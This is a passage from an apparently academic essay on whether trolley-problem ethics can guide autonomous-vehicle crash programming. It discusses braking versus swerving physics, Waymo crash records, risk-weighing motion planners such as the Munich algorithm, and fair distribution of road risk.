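At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the car needs 12.3 m and 1.77 seconds to stop. If it uses all its grip for steering instead, it travels 9.9 m forwards in the 0.71 seconds it takes to move 2 m sideways.

| | 50 km/h | 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance needed to stop | 12.3 m | 49.1 m |
| Distance travelled during a 2 m sideways move | 9.9 m | 19.8 m |
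| Range of distances where only swerving avoids the obstacle | 2.4 m | 29.3 m |
| Time to cover that range at full speed | 0.17 s | 1.06 s |
| Impact speed if the car brakes at the near end of the range | 22 km/h | 77 km/h |

In town, the only obstacles a car can avoid by swerving but not by braking are those that appear between 9.9 m and 12.3 m ahead. Even in that range, braking greatly reduces the impact. If the obstacle appears 10 m ahead, a car that brakes in a straight line hits it at about 22 km/h. If the obstacle is closer than 9.9 m, the car will hit it either way, so it should brake to slow down as much as possible. Below about 40 km/h the range disappears, because the car can stop in less distance than it needs to swerve.

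At 100 km/h the range is much wider, because doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance but only doubles the swerving distance.

These figures leave out a good deal:

- **Delay:** Real cars take time to detect an obstacle and respond. A delay of 0.2 seconds adds 2.8 m to both distances at 50 km/h.
- **Straightening up:** After moving 2 m, the car is still travelling sideways at about 20 km/h. If it has only 2 m of room, it must straighten up within that space, which takes 14.0 m at 50 km/h and 28.0 m at 100 km/h. Swerving then has no advantage at the lower speed, but keeps a large one at the higher speed.
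- **Road surface:** If a wet road halves the grip, the range at 50 km/h grows to more than 10 m.
- **Braking while steering:** A car can do both. In the idealised model, the best combination reduces the swerving distance at 50 km/h from 9.9 m to about 9.5 m.

A car can brake while steering, which is a problem for Davnall's claim that swerving around something within a car's stopping distance is always "wildly risky". If a car travelling at 100 km/h brakes in a straight line towards an obstacle 35 m ahead, it hits the obstacle at about 54 km/h. If it instead uses about a fifth of its grip to move 2 m sideways, it keeps nearly all its braking force and reaches the same point at about 56 km/h. With a person in each position, the car could hit either one at almost the same speed, so it has a real choice between them. This also answers Himmelreich, because the collision is unavoidable and the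 car still has control.

A real car would not do quite this well, since it needs time to turn and its tyres do not share the load equally. But on fast roads, the limits of tyre grip alone do not rule out a forced choice. Davnall's physical argument is much stronger in towns, where most pedestrians are.

### Whether the car could tell

Davnall also argues that a car may not have enough information to justify swerving, and this applies on fast roads too. A car should swerve only if it has good reason to think that this will do less harm. Its sensors may be unable to count the people in a group seen from the side, because those in front hide those behind. The people may also move. If schoolchildren run into the road and the car swerves towards the pavement, some may jump back into its path. The car would also need to know how much grip the road has, how high the kerb is and whether there is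 a ditch in the verge.

Davnall applies this even to an empty car on a straight road with flat verges, when the only person nearby steps out in front of it. That seems too strict. If a car travelling at 100 km/h is 35 m from an obstacle and the next lane is visibly clear, it has a lot to gain from changing lanes, which drivers routinely do safely. Steering towards a place where there are people is harder to justify.

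Sylvester and Raff point out that a car would have to predict who the people are and how likely each is to die, and each prediction has its own error rate. These errors matter more when real dilemmas are rare. Suppose a car has a special instruction to swerve in a dilemma, and a real dilemma occurs once every 12 billion miles, as in Schwartz's illustration. If the car wrongly detects a dilemma once every 100 million miles, it will make 120 unnecessary swerves for each correct one. Even if the correct swerve saves four lives, the 120 unnecessary ones could easily kill more than four people.

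Because dilemmas are rare, a special instruction for them is dangerous unless the car is extremely good at recognising them. As Himmelreich argues, their rarity doesn't make them irrelevant. An ordinary motion planner has a similar problem, since a false detection may make it swerve even if it has no rule about dilemmas.

A car can face a dilemma that its software doesn't detect. Its design then determines who dies, even if the software never counts the people at risk.

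### Braking as the default

In a December 2025 article, Hölzer proposed that braking should be the default in crashes and evasive action the exception. Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz but wrote the article as a doctoral student and in a personal capacity.

Under this proposal, a car may take evasive action only if it can reliably estimate the added risk and judge whether it is acceptable. Other road users, including some the car has not detected, may react unpredictably. A car that leaves the road may also lose grip, roll over or cause another accident. Hölzer concludes that braking is the right response "until such uncertainties can be adequately managed". Better sensors and predictions could therefore justify more exceptions.

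A car that by default brakes and stays in its lane leaves the harm with whoever is in front of it. The distinction between doing and allowing harm does not seem to justify this default when the car itself is the danger. But Hölzer and Davnall defend it because a braking car is slower and easier to predict. If they are right, we don't need to decide whether a car that stays in its lane kills people or lets them die.

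Hölzer also argues that dilemmas on the road will mostly result from someone breaking the law, and that it is ethically questionable to weigh the lives of law-abiding people against those of the people who caused the danger. This argument supports braking when a reckless pedestrian is in front of the car and an innocent one is on the pavement. It supports braking less strongly when a truck driver has strayed into the car's lane, because the people in the car may be the innocent ones.

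Braking by default is also not enough if the brakes have failed. Davnall answers that such failures are rare and seldom unpredictable, and that a car should monitor its brakes and require a service well before they fail. These precautions would make such failures less common, but designers still need to decide what the car should do if one happens.

Braking hard can also be dangerous when another vehicle is close behind. In Davnall's example, a tarpaulin blows off a vehicle in the next lane and lands in front of a car with a large truck close behind it. Hitting the tarpaulin would probably do little harm, but if the car brakes as hard as it can, the truck may run into the car. The truck driver would be at fault for following too closely, but the people in the car could still be hurt. Davnall thinks the car would ideally brake more gently, but worries about letting cars judge which objects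 are safe to hit.

Davnall also does not resolve Nyholm and Smids's case, in which a car can avoid an oncoming truck only by swerving onto a pavement where there is a pedestrian. Braking will not stop the truck, but it gives the truck driver more room to correct the mistake and lets the car turn more sharply if it has to. If the kerb is low and there is enough distance, Davnall thinks the car's occupants may be safer if the car mounts the kerb and then stops. That would not protect the pedestrian, so braking does not remove the dilemma in this case.

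Braking hard in the lane is therefore a good default for town driving. It is less clearly the best response on fast roads, where designers should at least let a car move into a lane that its sensors show is empty.

### What driverless taxis have met

The largest record of driverless travel comes from Waymo, a taxi company owned by Alphabet. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury. The 95% reduction means about three crashes instead of nearly 60. Seven crashes injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93.

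These are the company's own figures. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covering 56 million miles, found 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. In outside research, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's rate was higher than human drivers' only in Austin.

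We cannot learn from statistics like these whether any of the cars faced a dilemma, so we have to look at individual crashes. On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo was driving at 17 mph (27 km/h) near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. According to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a nine-year-old got out of the fifth car, went towards its front and crossed quickly between that car and a large SUV. The Waymo braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb, and reported minor injuries.

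According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV, and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. At the grip assumed above, slowing that much would take about 0.6 seconds and 3.2 m, and the car would have stopped about half a metre further on. In the company's model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

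This was a dangerous moment but not a dilemma. The car had no passenger whose safety it could trade against the child's. The queue of cars was on its left, and the kerb she was heading for was on its right. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, noted that other children, a crossing guard and double-parked vehicles were nearby. At 17 mph, the idealised car can stop in 3.7 m but needs 5.4 m to move 2 m sideways, so braking was the better response. It is more useful to ask whether the car should have been going even that fast past a queue outside a school, which is a question of everyday risk.

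A crash in Los Angeles on 26 July 2026 was closer to the truck case. According to The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, which summarises Waymo's report to the regulator, a car hit a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and ran into the front left of a Waymo. The pedestrian was seriously injured, and two people in the Waymo said they were hurt. This would have been a dilemma if the Waymo could have escaped only by seriously harming somebody else. The oncoming car alone doesn't establish that, because the Waymo may have had nowhere to go or too little time to move.

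In some other crashes, the Waymo had even less to decide. In Miami Beach in July 2026, a car making a U-turn hit a cyclist and knocked the bicycle into a Waymo that had already stopped (The Machine Record, *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*). In Dallas in August, an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him into a Waymo, and he died (Ardary, 2026, *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*).

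Waymo said that one of its cars was yielding to a pedestrian in Denver that month when a human driver ran into the back of it, and police cited the driver for following too closely (Metzger, 2026, *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*). The crash is a mild example of how protecting a person in front of a car can endanger people behind it. Front-to-rear collisions are also the largest group in Waymo's injury data, with 88 of about 180 crashes.

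None of these crashes was clearly a dilemma. But crash reports mostly describe what a car did, not what else it could have done. If a car faced a dilemma and braked, the result might look like an ordinary collision.

The distance is also too short to show that dilemmas are extremely rare. At Schwartz's rate, there was only about a 2% chance that Waymo's cars would meet even one in 271 million miles. Even if we could confirm that they met none, the true rate might still be as high as one in 90 million miles, by the usual statistical rule for events that have not yet happened. At that rate, cars worldwide would meet more than 100,000 dilemmas a year.

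Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways. Quartz (2026) reports a similar concern from analysts, who note that the cars use only urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The record is therefore good evidence about town driving, where braking usually works best, but much weaker evidence about higher speeds, where steering matters more.

### If it never happens

Keeling thinks cars might well face dilemmas. In one standard example, a bus swerves into a car's lane on a two-lane bridge, and the car must hit either the bus or the side of the bridge. The Los Angeles crash began in much the same way. But Keeling is willing to suppose that cars will never face a dilemma, because he thinks trolley cases would still be relevant, just as the ideal gas law is relevant to real gases.

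He is right that a case can test a moral claim without ever occurring. But people usually bring trolley cases into car design because they think cars will need instructions for them, and a car that never has to choose between victims needs no rule for choosing. A distinction such as that between killing and letting die would then matter to designers only if it also arose in situations that cars do meet and sometimes favoured a different manoeuvre from the one that would best reduce harm. In town, the distinction and the aim of reducing harm will usually favour the same manoeuvre, since a car that brakes in its lane loses speed and stays away from people on the pavement. They are more likely to conflict when a truck is coming the other way or when the car is going too fast to stop.

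## Certain outcomes and risky ones

The deaths in trolley cases are certain, but even a car that can choose whom to hit will seldom know that anyone is going to die. This is probably the most common reason for denying that trolley cases can guide crash programming. Krügel and Uhl cite five works, including Nyholm and Smids's, that criticise dilemma cases because real traffic involves risk. The legal scholar Barbara Fried drew the most sweeping conclusion. *What does matter?* (Fried 2012) describes trolley cases as ones in which the agent knows the consequences in advance, the victims are identifiable people close by, and the decision comes up only once. But outside crime, Fried argues, nearly all harm comes from useful activities that pose some risk to people nobody can yet identify. Driving is an obvious example. Fried thinks that nonconsequentialist principles will matter only at the margins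 if they cannot deal with such risks.

Berkey replies in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic* that there is no fundamental difference between certain and risky outcomes, because we can first work out what to do under certainty, and we can also write trolley cases that state a probability for each outcome. This answers a complaint about the cases, but not Fried's complaint, which is about the principles. Answering Fried requires showing what a principle about killing implies for a 2% chance of killing.

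### Risk management instead of dilemmas

Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, proposed that engineers borrow risk management methods from industries such as nuclear power. In one example, a car estimates a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70% chance that she will run into the road, and a 98% chance that its blind spot is clear. Whether the car should change lanes depends on these probabilities and on how bad it would be to hit the pedestrian or another car.

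Risk analysts combine the two as in Keeling's formula for expected utility, with severity in place of moral value. The result is the path's expected harm:

Expected harm = Σ pᵢ × sᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of outcome i and sᵢ is its severity. If we measure severity in deaths, a reactor with a 0.01% chance of a meltdown that would kill 10,000 people has an expected harm of one death.

Goodall illustrates the method with a patent that Google obtained in 2015. A car is waiting behind a large truck that hides the traffic light, and could move into the left lane for a better view. The patent assigns each possible bad result a severity and a probability, and multiplies them to get a penalty. Hitting a pedestrian has a severity of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, so its penalty is 1. The penalty for being hit from behind is 3. If the car was planning to turn right, interfering with the turn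 has a severity of 50 but is certain, so its penalty is 50, compared with 6.5 for the four collision risks combined.

Goodall warns that these figures are only examples. Still, they show how an inconvenience that is certain to happen can outweigh a small chance of killing someone, and that the result depends on the severity someone chose for each outcome.

Goodall likes the method partly because investigators could look up a car's calculations after a crash, and partly because it always recommends some action. A strict ranking of rules can lead to worse outcomes. If a car must avoid hitting other vehicles above all else, it may speed up for a 1% chance of avoiding a collision when it could have braked and made the collision much milder.

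Goodall doesn't want to abandon dilemmas altogether, because they can expose a bad rule. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, and only one is wearing a helmet. A car that minimises expected harm will always hit the one with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Many people would find this unfair, and the trolley-style case makes the unfairness easy to see.

### Three people at 2% or one at 4%

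Now suppose that a car can take either of two paths, and that neither is free of danger:

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 3 | 1 |
| Each person's risk of death | 2% | 4% |
| Expected deaths | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Highest risk anyone faces | 2% | 4% |

A car that minimises expected deaths takes path B, while one that minimises the highest risk to any one person takes path A. The person on path B can object that the car is exposing him to twice the risk that anyone would face if it took path A. The three people on path A can reply that taking their path would lead to more expected deaths.

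This is the old disagreement about whether the claims of several people can add up to outweigh the claim of one. If anything, risk makes it harder to resolve. In Switch, someone dies on either track, so a rule to protect the worst-placed person does not settle the choice, and people who hold that rule can still support saving the five. When the risks differ in size, the same rule does settle the choice, and it can conflict with saving the greater number.

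Governments put a price on preventing a death when they choose safety improvements, and the US Department of Transportation's figure was then $9.4 million. But nobody thinks that paying this amount would entitle you to kill someone, or consults it before rescuing trapped miners. Goodall therefore proposes a compromise in which the weight given to a life rises steeply as death becomes more likely. If we square each person's risk before adding, for instance, path A scores 0.0012 and path B scores 0.0016, so the car takes path A. If the lone person's risk were 3%, path B would score 0.0009 and the car would take that path, even though the lone person would still face the highest risk of anyone.

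To decide whether to square the risks, cube them or leave them alone, we have to judge how much more it matters to protect someone from a large risk than to protect several people from smaller ones. We can't derive that judgment from facts about driving.

### The Munich planner

A group at the Technical University of Munich has written software that makes this choice explicitly. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) set out the idea. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) described a working motion planner, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2023.

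The planner generates many possible paths at each step and estimates the risk each path poses to every road user. A neural network predicts where other road users will go, which gives a probability of collision. The planner multiplies this by an estimate of harm between 0 and 1, based on how likely such a collision is to injure someone seriously. The estimate uses the speeds and masses of both parties, the angle and place of impact, and whether the person is inside a vehicle. It excludes damage to property and personal characteristics such as age.

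Mass matters because the lighter party changes speed more. If a 1,500 kg car hits a cyclist at a relative speed of 30 km/h, and she and her bicycle together weigh 90 kg, her speed changes by about 28 km/h and the car's by less than 2 km/h.

The planner then adds up a cost for the way each path distributes risk:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

- J_B is the average risk across all road users. A low value means little risk overall.
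- J_E is the average difference in risk between any two road users. A low value means that they share the risk equally.
- J_M depends on the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely it is.
- J_R reduces the weight of risks to people who are responsible for the danger.

Each *w* is a weight that someone has to set. The 2021 paper explains why the planner combines several principles. If its decisions were based only on equality, it would choose two certain deaths over a 1% chance of scratching one person, because the two people who died would have fared equally. If it minimized only the greatest possible harm, it would choose certain, nearly fatal injuries to any number of people over a 1% chance of killing one.

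Combining the principles avoids these results, but it can produce odd ones of its own. In the example above, everyone at risk could be killed, so J_M is the same for both paths. Assume that nobody is to blame, and give the other two terms equal weights of 1. The planner's choice then depends on how many people are nearby who are in no danger at all:

| People the planner counts | Cost of path A | Cost of path B | Choice |
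|---|---|---|---|
| The four people at risk | 0.025 | 0.030 | A |
| The four, and one person safe on either path | 0.024 | 0.024 | Tie |
| The four, and two people safe on either path | 0.022 | 0.020 | B |

The equality term causes this. Each safe person differs in risk from three people on path A but from only one on path B, so adding safe people makes path A look more unequal relative to path B. It is hard to see why two people safe in a parked car should affect which pedestrians are put in danger. The 2021 version adds the risks and differences instead of averaging them, but this only delays the switch by one person.

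The responsibility term has a problem too. In the formulas printed in the 2022 version, J_B is an average while J_R is a plain sum. With four road users, a person who is half responsible for the danger would then count negatively, and the car could lower its costs by putting that person at more risk. According to the text, the planner should never do this without some benefit, so the formula presumably contains a slip.

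Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately leave the weights open. They think that society should agree on them and that countries, or even individual users, might want different ones.

### A limit that lapses in an emergency

The planner also has a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking some cyclists would exceed it, the car stays behind them, no matter how much time overtaking would save. The limit works a little like a moral constraint, because no benefit to other people, however large, allows the car to exceed it.

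But the limit applies only when the car has a path that stays within it. When every path exceeds the limit, the planner ignores speed and comfort and picks the path with the lowest risk cost. With a limit of 3% for any one person, the car in the example would have to take path A, whatever the weights. A realistic limit would be far lower, so both paths would exceed it and the choice would depend on the weights. The limit therefore protects people on ordinary journeys but not in a dilemma, where a constraint against sacrificing someone would matter most.

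Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenes, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a standard one that ignored risk. They gave all the principles equal weight and looked at the 100 highest risks for each group. The ethical planner's own car faced about the same risk as the selfish planner's, while other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less risk than they did with the selfish planner.

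This suggests that a car can often protect others with little added risk to its passengers. The evidence is weaker for actual injuries, because there were few simulated crashes and the two planners caused similar harm to other road users in them. The simulated road users also didn't react to the car, so the test left out the responsibility term. The results don't show how people would behave around such a car, or whether equal weights are right.

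### Risk from the other person's side

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded to the Munich planner with a comment in the same journal, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) report in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* that critics have objected that some of the planner's principles are out of context and can directly oppose each other. The example with paths A and B supports the second objection, although there would be little need to weight the principles if they never conflicted.

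Tolksdorf and colleagues object instead that the Munich planner estimates every risk from the car's own point of view. When a car overtakes through another driver's blind spot, its sensors may show plenty of room, but the other driver does not know it is there. Their own planner therefore estimates how predictable the car's next move is to other road users. They also say that the Munich planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. That seems mistaken, since the Munich planner's harm estimate depends on mass and on whether people are inside a vehicle.

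A simulation study compared three settings across 683 scenarios. An egoistic car minimised risk as estimated from its own perspective, an altruistic car minimised risk as estimated from other road users' perspective, and a collective car minimised the average of the two. Compared with the egoistic car, the collective car took on 7.5% to 8.7% more risk itself and reduced each other road user's risk by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic car produced the highest total risk because it took on so much itself. When other road users could predict its behaviour well, the collective car drove more assertively and merged into a narrow gap.

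As in Munich, the other vehicles did not react, and the researchers had to set by hand how uncertain each driver was about the car. The averaging is also a moral choice, because "self" would get the same half share whether the car carried one passenger or four.

Other planners rank road users instead of weighing them. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes one that reduces the risk to each in order of priority. This avoids having to set weights, but if the planner strictly ranks pedestrians above passengers, the smallest reduction in a pedestrian's risk justifies any increase in a passenger's. Goodall found much the same fault in strict rules. The 2025 paper itself uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and argues that cars need to do more than react ethically in rare emergencies.

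### Can a constraint cover a chance of harm?

All these planners work with amounts of risk, and none has a rule like "do not use a person as a means". Such a rule is easy enough to apply when death is certain. But we also need to know whether it forbids the car with failed brakes, in the earlier case, from using a family's car as a cushion when the chance of killing someone inside is only 3%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that the standard theory, on which we should maximise expected value, may not easily accommodate absolute constraints.

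If the rule forbids any action that might kill someone in this way, it forbids too much, including stopping behind a fallen cyclist to shield her.

We might instead require that the chance of killing someone stay below 5%. But suppose that a car makes two manoeuvres, each with a 4% chance of killing a different person. Each is permissible on its own, yet the chance that at least one person dies is nearly 8%, so the pair seems impermissible. A defender can answer that the limit applies to each potential victim separately, and that nobody here faced more than a 4% chance of death. This is a good answer, because each person holds their own right against being used. But it leaves open how many people a car may expose to a 4% risk, so we still have to take the number of people into account.

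A third possibility is to give extra weight to risks that we impose on people by using them. If this weight is 10, pushing the man off the footbridge counts as ten deaths against five and is wrong, but a 10% chance of killing him counts as one death against five and is permissible. There is still a constraint against using people, but it is no longer absolute, because it would also be permissible to push him to save eleven people.

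In *Non-consequentialist principles under conditions of uncertainty*, Nelkin and Rickless (2023) give the most direct answer to Fried. They consider a variant of the trolley problem and ask whether it matters that someone we lead onto the main track has only a small or moderate chance of being killed. As Lillehammer summarises their view, imposing a risk on someone is itself a kind of harm, and innocent people have a right not to be put at risk, though other considerations can override it. They argue that if the doctrine of double effect is sound for deaths that are certain, there can be a probabilistic version too.

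For the car with failed brakes, a 3% risk to the family would then need a stronger justification than a 3% risk to a pedestrian whom the car passes too closely. But Nelkin and Rickless also argue that we should not expect the seriousness of the wrong to rise in proportion to the risk. A fixed weight of 10 is therefore too simple, and their framework doesn't supply a formula to replace it.

It is debatable whether risk is itself a harm. Someone who sleeps through a danger and wakes up unhurt does not seem any worse off. But the argument doesn't need risk to be a harm, because people may have a right not to be endangered even if the danger alone does them no harm. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, accepts that spelling out such a right leads to notorious puzzles, and suggests that probability may be the wrong measure of risk. Roughly, the alternative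 measures risk by how abnormal events would have to be for the harm to occur. A child running out from behind an ice-cream van may be no more probable than a sudden steering failure, but it is less abnormal, and a driver who ignores that possibility more obviously wrongs the child.

In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar argues that the basic ideas of decision theory are compatible with believing in duties, although people who believe in duties have been slow to use them. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach defends moral constraints against the charge that they give no satisfactory verdict when we will only probably violate them. So Fried's conclusion looks premature. But philosophers haven't agreed on which version of a constraint to adopt, and an engineer cannot program a constraint without choosing one.

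People's reactions to trolley cases that involve probabilities help only a little with that choice. In *Trolley Problems Reimagined*, Nelkin, McKenzie and colleagues asked participants whether someone should fire a rocket that would destroy a missile and save five people, but might kill others. Participants were about as willing to say yes when the rocket had a 1% chance of killing 100 people as when it would certainly kill one. But when they had to choose between certainly killing one person and a 25% chance of killing four, they tended to choose the 25% chance.

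Some other answers are hard to defend. To save two people, participants accepted raising the risk to four bystanders from 0% to 25%, but not from 75% to 100%. They also had no clear preference between raising it from 0% to 95% and raising it from 95% to 100%, though the first adds 3.8 expected deaths and the second adds 0.2. A designer who copied these reactions would let several people die rather than make one death certain.

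### Before and after the outcome is known

The preference for spreading risk depends on when we judge a person's claim. Suppose a manufacturer must choose between two settings. One exposes each of 200 people to a 1% risk of death, and exactly two of them will die. The other will certainly kill one identified person.

If we compare individual complaints before anyone is harmed (the *ex ante* view), the first setting is better, because the strongest complaint against it is a 1% chance of dying, while the strongest complaint against the second is certain death. If we judge the outcome afterwards (the *ex post* view), the first setting is worse, because it has killed two people, each of whom has lost as much as the one person would have lost under the second.

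Both views have problems. On the *ex ante* view, spreading a policy's dangers over more people could make it more acceptable, even if more people died. On the *ex post* view, it is hard to justify driving at all, because some cyclist will eventually die so that many people can get to work faster, and no single commuter would lose anything comparable by staying at home.

A German government ethics commission made a similar distinction in 2017. Geisslinger and colleagues report that it rejected sacrificing innocent people to save other potential victims, but allowed minimising the number of victims when this relies on estimated probabilities and the victims' identities are not yet known.

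This distinction suits a decision made in the factory, but its implications are less clear once a car is choosing between paths A and B. In trolley cases, we know both who the victim is and that he will die. Here, we can identify the person on path B because he is standing in front of the car, but he will probably survive. If being identifiable gives him a special claim, he has that claim even though his risk of death is only 4%. If his claim depends on how likely he is to die, it is weak and differs only in degree from the claims of the people on path A. Designers would have to decide whether identifiability or the likelihood of death matters, and a trolley case that varied one without the other would be a sensible way to start.

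### How much room to leave a cyclist

Risk also arises without an emergency. Himmelreich proposes studying ordinary driving situations instead of trolley cases, partly because cars encounter them on such a large scale. In an example from Geisslinger and colleagues, a car passing between a cyclist and a truck has to choose its position in the lane. Moving away from the truck makes the car's passengers safer and the cyclist less safe.

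On any one trip, the difference in risk is tiny. But suppose that passing 20 cm closer raises a cyclist's risk of death by one in 100 million, and that a fleet of cars passes cyclists a billion times a year. The fleet would then kill ten more cyclists a year, although no car ever faced a choice between lives. Cars with the same software make the same choice every time, while a human driver's habits vary from day to day.

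Goodall discusses a 2014 Google patent in which an autonomous car drives in the middle lane of a motorway, between a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. The autonomous car moves towards the small car to reduce the total danger. Over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, and nobody would have consulted either group. Similarly, a car that kept a greater distance behind vehicles that do a lot of damage in crashes would hit smaller, cheaper cars more often. If poorer people mostly own those cars, they would bear more of the risk.

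The car in the middle lane may well minimise expected harm, but the objection is that it does so by making the same people worse off every time. The person on path B has a similar complaint, though in the car's case the risk is much smaller and the choice comes up every day.

According to Lillehammer, William FitzPatrick argues that the bystander in Switch may turn the trolley because of reasonable norms about sharing the risk of death in public places. This argument seems to fit roads better than tracks, because people who use the same streets expose one another to danger and can reasonably ask that the rules not always put it on the same people. It also fits the footbridge case well, since people crossing a bridge have reason to accept some risk from traffic but not the risk of being used to stop a trolley.

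### Passengers and everyone else

Berkey applies fair sharing to the people inside and outside autonomous vehicles. In one case, a small car driven by a human has stopped across a country road, with a passenger on its exposed side. An autonomous SUV with one occupant cannot stop in time. A truck is coming the other way, and if the SUV cuts across its lane, the truck will probably swerve into the small car.

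| What the SUV does | Its own occupant | Expected deaths in the small car |
|---|---|---|
| Continues in its lane | 10% risk of moderately serious injury, otherwise probably a minor one | About 1 |
| Hits a concrete wall | 30% risk of serious injury, 2% risk of death | 0 |
| Crosses to the far side of the road | 90% chance of no injury | About 1.3 |

The last figure comes from a 70% chance that the truck hits the small car and a 90% chance that both people in it then die. An SUV programmed to put its occupant first would cross the road, which is the safest option for the occupant and the most dangerous for everyone else.

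Berkey is concerned with the long period when autonomous and human-driven cars will share the roads. Autonomous cars will largely determine how their collisions with other cars turn out. If they always favour their occupants, the people in other cars will suffer more of the harm. Berkey expects wealthier people to own and use autonomous cars first, so the rich would become safer partly by making the poor less safe. Berkey concludes that manufacturers must not program cars to give their occupants systematic priority, even though many customers would like them to.

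But in this case, minimising expected harm already favours the wall. The fairness principle would make a difference only where putting the occupant first did not increase the total harm, or where reducing the total meant always burdening the same group. Goodall's middle-lane patent is a better example of that. The argument about wealth also depends on who uses the cars. Berkey expects individual rides to cost more at first than owning an ordinary car, so taxis would not remove the inequality, but that could change as fares fall.

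Pedestrians and cyclists are a more lasting reason to limit priority for passengers, because they will have no protective bodywork however cheap the cars become. Berkey accepts that fairness may require a different division of risk with them. The Munich results suggest that this need not leave passengers much worse off. People may also be more willing to bear their share of risk than surveys about certain death imply, since Krügel and Uhl's participants accepted some risk to themselves to benefit others.

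### Putting the trolley back into the planner

In a press release carried by the German news service idw, Geisslinger said that cars previously faced an "either/or choice" in ethical decisions, whereas the new algorithm weighs many risks and chooses from thousands of possible behaviours. More options help because one of them may be safe for everybody. If none is, the car still has to put some people at greater risk than others.

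In the 2021 paper, Geisslinger and colleagues test their principles directly on Switch. Total risk is 1 if the car kills one person and 5 if it kills five. The equality principle gives both options the same score if we count only the six people on the tracks, and so does the principle about the greatest harm. The combined planner therefore kills the one person, as long as total risk has any weight. Geisslinger and colleagues note that this agrees with most people's intuition.

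Geisslinger and colleagues do not apply their planner to Footbridge, but its answer would be the same as for diverting the trolley. The planner receives a list of people and how much risk each faces. In both cases, one person faces certain death under one option and five people face it under the other. No setting of the weights for total risk, equality and greatest harm can make the planner divert the trolley but not push the man. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish hitting one pedestrian while swerving from using an occupied microcar to stop a runaway car. Geisslinger and colleagues state that they also leave out the difference between acting and letting things take their course, because a car has no preset track.

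When a vehicle's planner weighs risks, the conflict between minimising total harm and protecting each individual becomes a choice of weights. This is an improvement in one respect, since people can inspect the weights and argue about them. The planner ignores how a person comes to be harmed, but only because it has no input for this. Engineers could add one, for example by giving extra weight to the risk of anyone whose presence makes a manoeuvre work. If the usual verdict on Footbridge is right, and it is wrong to push one person to their death to save five, that weight should be more than five when death is certain. It cannot be derived from the trolley cases when the risk of death is 4%, because the outcomes in those cases are certain.

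## Choosing a policy in advance and training a system to follow it

Whoever sets the weights in a motion planner does so long before any crash and for every car that will run the software, whereas the bystander in Switch chooses once, alone, about people he can see. This changes what a good decision has to take into account and who has to answer for it. Unlike the bystander, a design team must also get a machine to carry out its decision, and if the machine learns to drive from examples, there may be no place in the software to specify it.

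### One choice for many crashes

Designers have time to think, and Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, quotes Lin's view that having "the time to get it right" makes them more accountable when things go badly. Designers can also collect data and test a rule's effects. This matters more than the extra time because a rule has effects that a single act does not.

Fried complained that readers of trolley cases rarely have to consider what would happen if people applied the same principle on a large scale. Suppose a driver avoids a collision by mounting a pavement that looks empty, with a 1 in 200 chance of killing someone hidden from view. Most people would forgive her. If a fleet does the same thing 1,000 times a year, it will kill about five people a year. That may still be the better policy if the collisions would have killed more, but the company has to make that comparison, using figures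 the driver never had.

Other effects come from people learning what the cars do. Nobody in Switch chose where to stand because of what bystanders usually decide. On the road, a car that always hits the motorcyclist with the helmet, as in Goodall's example, gives riders a reason to ride without one. If pedestrians learn that cars swerve around anyone who steps out, more of them may step out. A swerving rule that saves ten lives a year in today's crashes fails to save lives overall if the new habit causes eleven more deaths a year. We could write a trolley case in which people respond to the rule, but we would have to make up the size of the response, which can only be measured by studying real traffic.

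### Who answers for the result

Nyholm writes that when a teacher presents the trolley problem, a student often asks whether you would go to jail for pushing the man off the bridge, and the teacher tells the student to set that question aside and say what would be right.

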